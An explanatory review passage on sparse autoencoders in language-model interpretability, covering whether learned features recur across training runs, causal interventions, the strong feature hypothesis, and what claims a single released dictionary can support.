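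The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, but it is far from random. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, which recovers 0.21 of the 0.27 in explained variance lost by freezing the decoder. The fully frozen versions reconstruct much worse and are clearly weaker at causal editing. They come close to full training only on classification, where the score is for the best of 73,728 latents and chance is 0.50.

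The soft-frozen result also implies that a dictionary could do well on all four measures while few of its directions recur. Suppose that two soft-frozen SAEs start from different seeds, and that one latent in each turns as far as it can towards the same feature. If the starting directions are perpendicular to the feature and to each other, each latent ends with a cosine of 0.6 to the feature, and the two latents have a cosine of only 0.6² = 0.36 with each other. This is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so they would be counted as unmatched.

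The causal editing score measures real changes in the model's answers. Researchers replace some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model's answer for the country changes to Japan while its answer for the language stays French. They train a mask to choose which latents to swap. Because the mask can combine many latents, a good score shows that some set of them carries the information, but not that any one of them is a unit of the model.

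Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin also criticizes these tests, concluding in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should stop using two SAEBench measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. Those are the two measures on which Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE scored slightly below an ordinary one, so its lower scores are weak evidence that it is worse.

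### Real features that do not recur

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the features are known to exist. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

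When some features were much rarer than others, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. The rare features were also real, since the researchers had put them in the data. If a latent for a rare feature appears in only one run of an SAE on a language model, the other runs may have missed the feature. Features with several dimensions can also fail to recur because each run may learn different axes for the same subspace.

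Relying on recurrence alone would favour features for common concepts. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent across runs, so researchers could overlook them.

### Changing the text instead of the seed

Most tests of recurrence use the same text in every run, so they can't rule out the text as the source of a latent. Song and colleagues say they did not systematically test changes of training data or domain. In the few existing comparisons, by Wang and colleagues on language models and Fel and colleagues on vision models, changing the data lowered agreement. Moving from web text to something much narrower, such as children's stories, would probably have a larger effect.

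If a latent disappears when the SAE is trained on different text, the model may still have the feature. For example, an SAE trained on children's stories will have no latent for Supreme Court citations, because the stories never make the language model represent one. But the latent may instead have captured a regularity in the original text that the model doesn't use, so its disappearance is hard to interpret.

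Recurrence across different texts is more informative than disappearance, especially if the texts have little in common. But any two English texts share most of their common words, so a latent for "the" would easily recur. A fuller experiment would use a trained model and one with random weights, and train a separate SAE on each of two texts for each model. It would then run all four SAEs on a third text and compare when their latents are active. A latent that appears with both texts, but only in the trained model, would be hard to explain by the text alone.

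### What interventions add

Changing an activation along a direction and observing the output most directly tests whether later layers respond to that direction. If removing a latent doesn't change the output on any relevant text, the latent probably reflects a pattern in the activations that the model doesn't use in its computation, though other latents could be compensating for its loss.

An intervention that has the expected effect identifies the feature's direction only loosely. Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.7 with the model's true feature. Adding a vector of length 1 along the latent moves the activation by 0.7 along the feature and by 0.71 perpendicular to it. The expected effect may well appear, even though about half of the squared length is perpendicular to the feature. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one participant asks how researchers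 would know the ideal behaviour after such an intervention well enough to tell a true feature from a close neighbour.

Researchers also need interventions to find out how the model divides up the same information. If an input has *k* attributes from each of two groups, such as colours and shapes, separate latents for every attribute give 2*k* active latents, and a latent for every colour-shape pair gives *k*². Pair latents are sparser when *k* is 1 (1 active latent against 2), but separate latents are sparser when *k* is 3 (6 against 9). According to the post, the model need not use whichever version has the lower L0, so training an SAE on one layer's activations can't show which one the model uses. Researchers could change only the colour and check whether later layers respond in the same way for every shape.

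Some commenters doubt that this matters much. One argues that if an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", adding up their effects gives the effect of red, and that knowing which human concepts a model represents would already be a great achievement. The authors reply that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but are hard to interpret. This is a fair answer to the claim that any faithful description is good enough, but a weaker one to someone who wants readable labels and does not claim to have found the model's own units.

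### Is there a list to find?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not as a complete, universal list of what the model uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful categories, which can be divided further. Leask and colleagues, who studied width, similarly advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

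Song and colleagues object to this kind of scepticism, arguing that suitable SAEs and training can achieve high consistency and that researchers should report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They accept that longer training may be a better use of compute for a one-off study, but want researchers to list the missing consistency test as a limitation. They also say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness to the model. Their results therefore address only part of Paulo and Belrose's conclusion. Even if every training run learned the same features, giving a PW-MCC of 1, the model might still use other units.

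For unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues look for reproducibility in the subspace that the latents span together, rather than in each latent separately. They warn that a single dictionary can hide this shared structure. Their view fits both the low match rates for some latents and the good reconstruction that every run achieves, but a subspace of several hundred dimensions is harder to label because it can't be described in one line.

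Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether models have such a list of features. Smith worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but wrote in a personal capacity. Considerable evidence supports the weak claim that models represent some things as directions. The strong claim is that directions with specific functions are enough to explain whatever the model does, and finding many examples of such directions does little to support it. For instance, a chess program might favour certain moves because its search keeps finding them, without any internal variable that stands for the preference. Smith calls this tacit representation.

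One reader replied to the post that no current experiment could distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and its being true with features that people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that clearly plays a role in the model's computation, but can't be described by single directions, would count against the hypothesis, and cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues found. Smith also argued that if the strong hypothesis is true, there is a true set of features, and a wide enough, well-tuned SAE should converge on it. Smith knew of no evidence for such convergence. But the artificial data used by Korznikov and colleagues had a true set of features, and three of four SAE types failed to find it, so failure to converge is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

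In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong, mainly because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to the idea that a direction has a meaning by itself, but directions could still be the units in which a model computes, whatever they mean. Smith considers that version more defensible, though still doubtful.

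### What one dictionary can support

Most people who use SAEs have one released dictionary and cannot retrain it, but they can test many claims without settling these disputes.

| Claim | Suitable test | Are other dictionaries needed? |
|---|---|---|
| This latent tracks X | Labelled text, including examples of X on which the latent is silent | No |
| The latent depends on what the model has learned | The same search on a copy of the model with random weights | Yes, one trained on the random copy |
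| The model uses this direction for X | Removing or adding it, compared with random directions of equal length | No |
| X is one of the model's own units | Interventions that compare rival decompositions | Yes, at several widths, L0 levels and seeds |
| The model has no feature for X | No single test is enough | Yes, along with methods other than SAEs |

A published description score is not enough to support the first claim, because these scores usually come from equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the latent. Suppose a description classifies 90% of each kind correctly, but only 1% of ordinary passages activate the latent. Then only about 8% of the ordinary passages that fit the description would activate it (0.9 / (0.9 + 9.9)). Users should measure errors on text where the latent activates as often as it will in their application. They should also collect examples of X independently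 of the latent, to find those that fail to activate it, for instance because of absorption.

If the latent passes the test, the result holds for that latent whether or not training with another seed would produce it, so a monitor built on a seed-specific latent can work well. But the user can't assume that someone with another dictionary will find the same latent, or that its boundaries match those of a unit in the model.

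Claims that a model lacks a feature are much harder to support, but they matter for some of the most ambitious uses of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features to verify a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. A missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature, since even the widest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for many London boroughs that the model could name.

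Suppose that a feature, if it exists, gets a latent in half of all runs, and that a researcher initially gives it a 50% chance of existing. One dictionary without the latent lowers that probability to 33%, and five independent dictionaries without it lower it to 3%. But this works only for features that get a latent with some seeds. If the feature is too rare for that width, or if the objective always merges it with another, all five dictionaries will lack the latent whether or not the feature exists. Using two widths from Gemma Scope helps with rare features, but those dictionaries all come from one seed.

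A direct search for X gives better evidence. The researcher can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe on the activations, with the random copy of the model as a control. If the probe does no better than the control at any layer, despite plenty of examples, they can reasonably say that the model has not learned a linear representation of X that shows up on this kind of text. The model could still represent X nonlinearly, or behave as if it had X without representing it explicitly.
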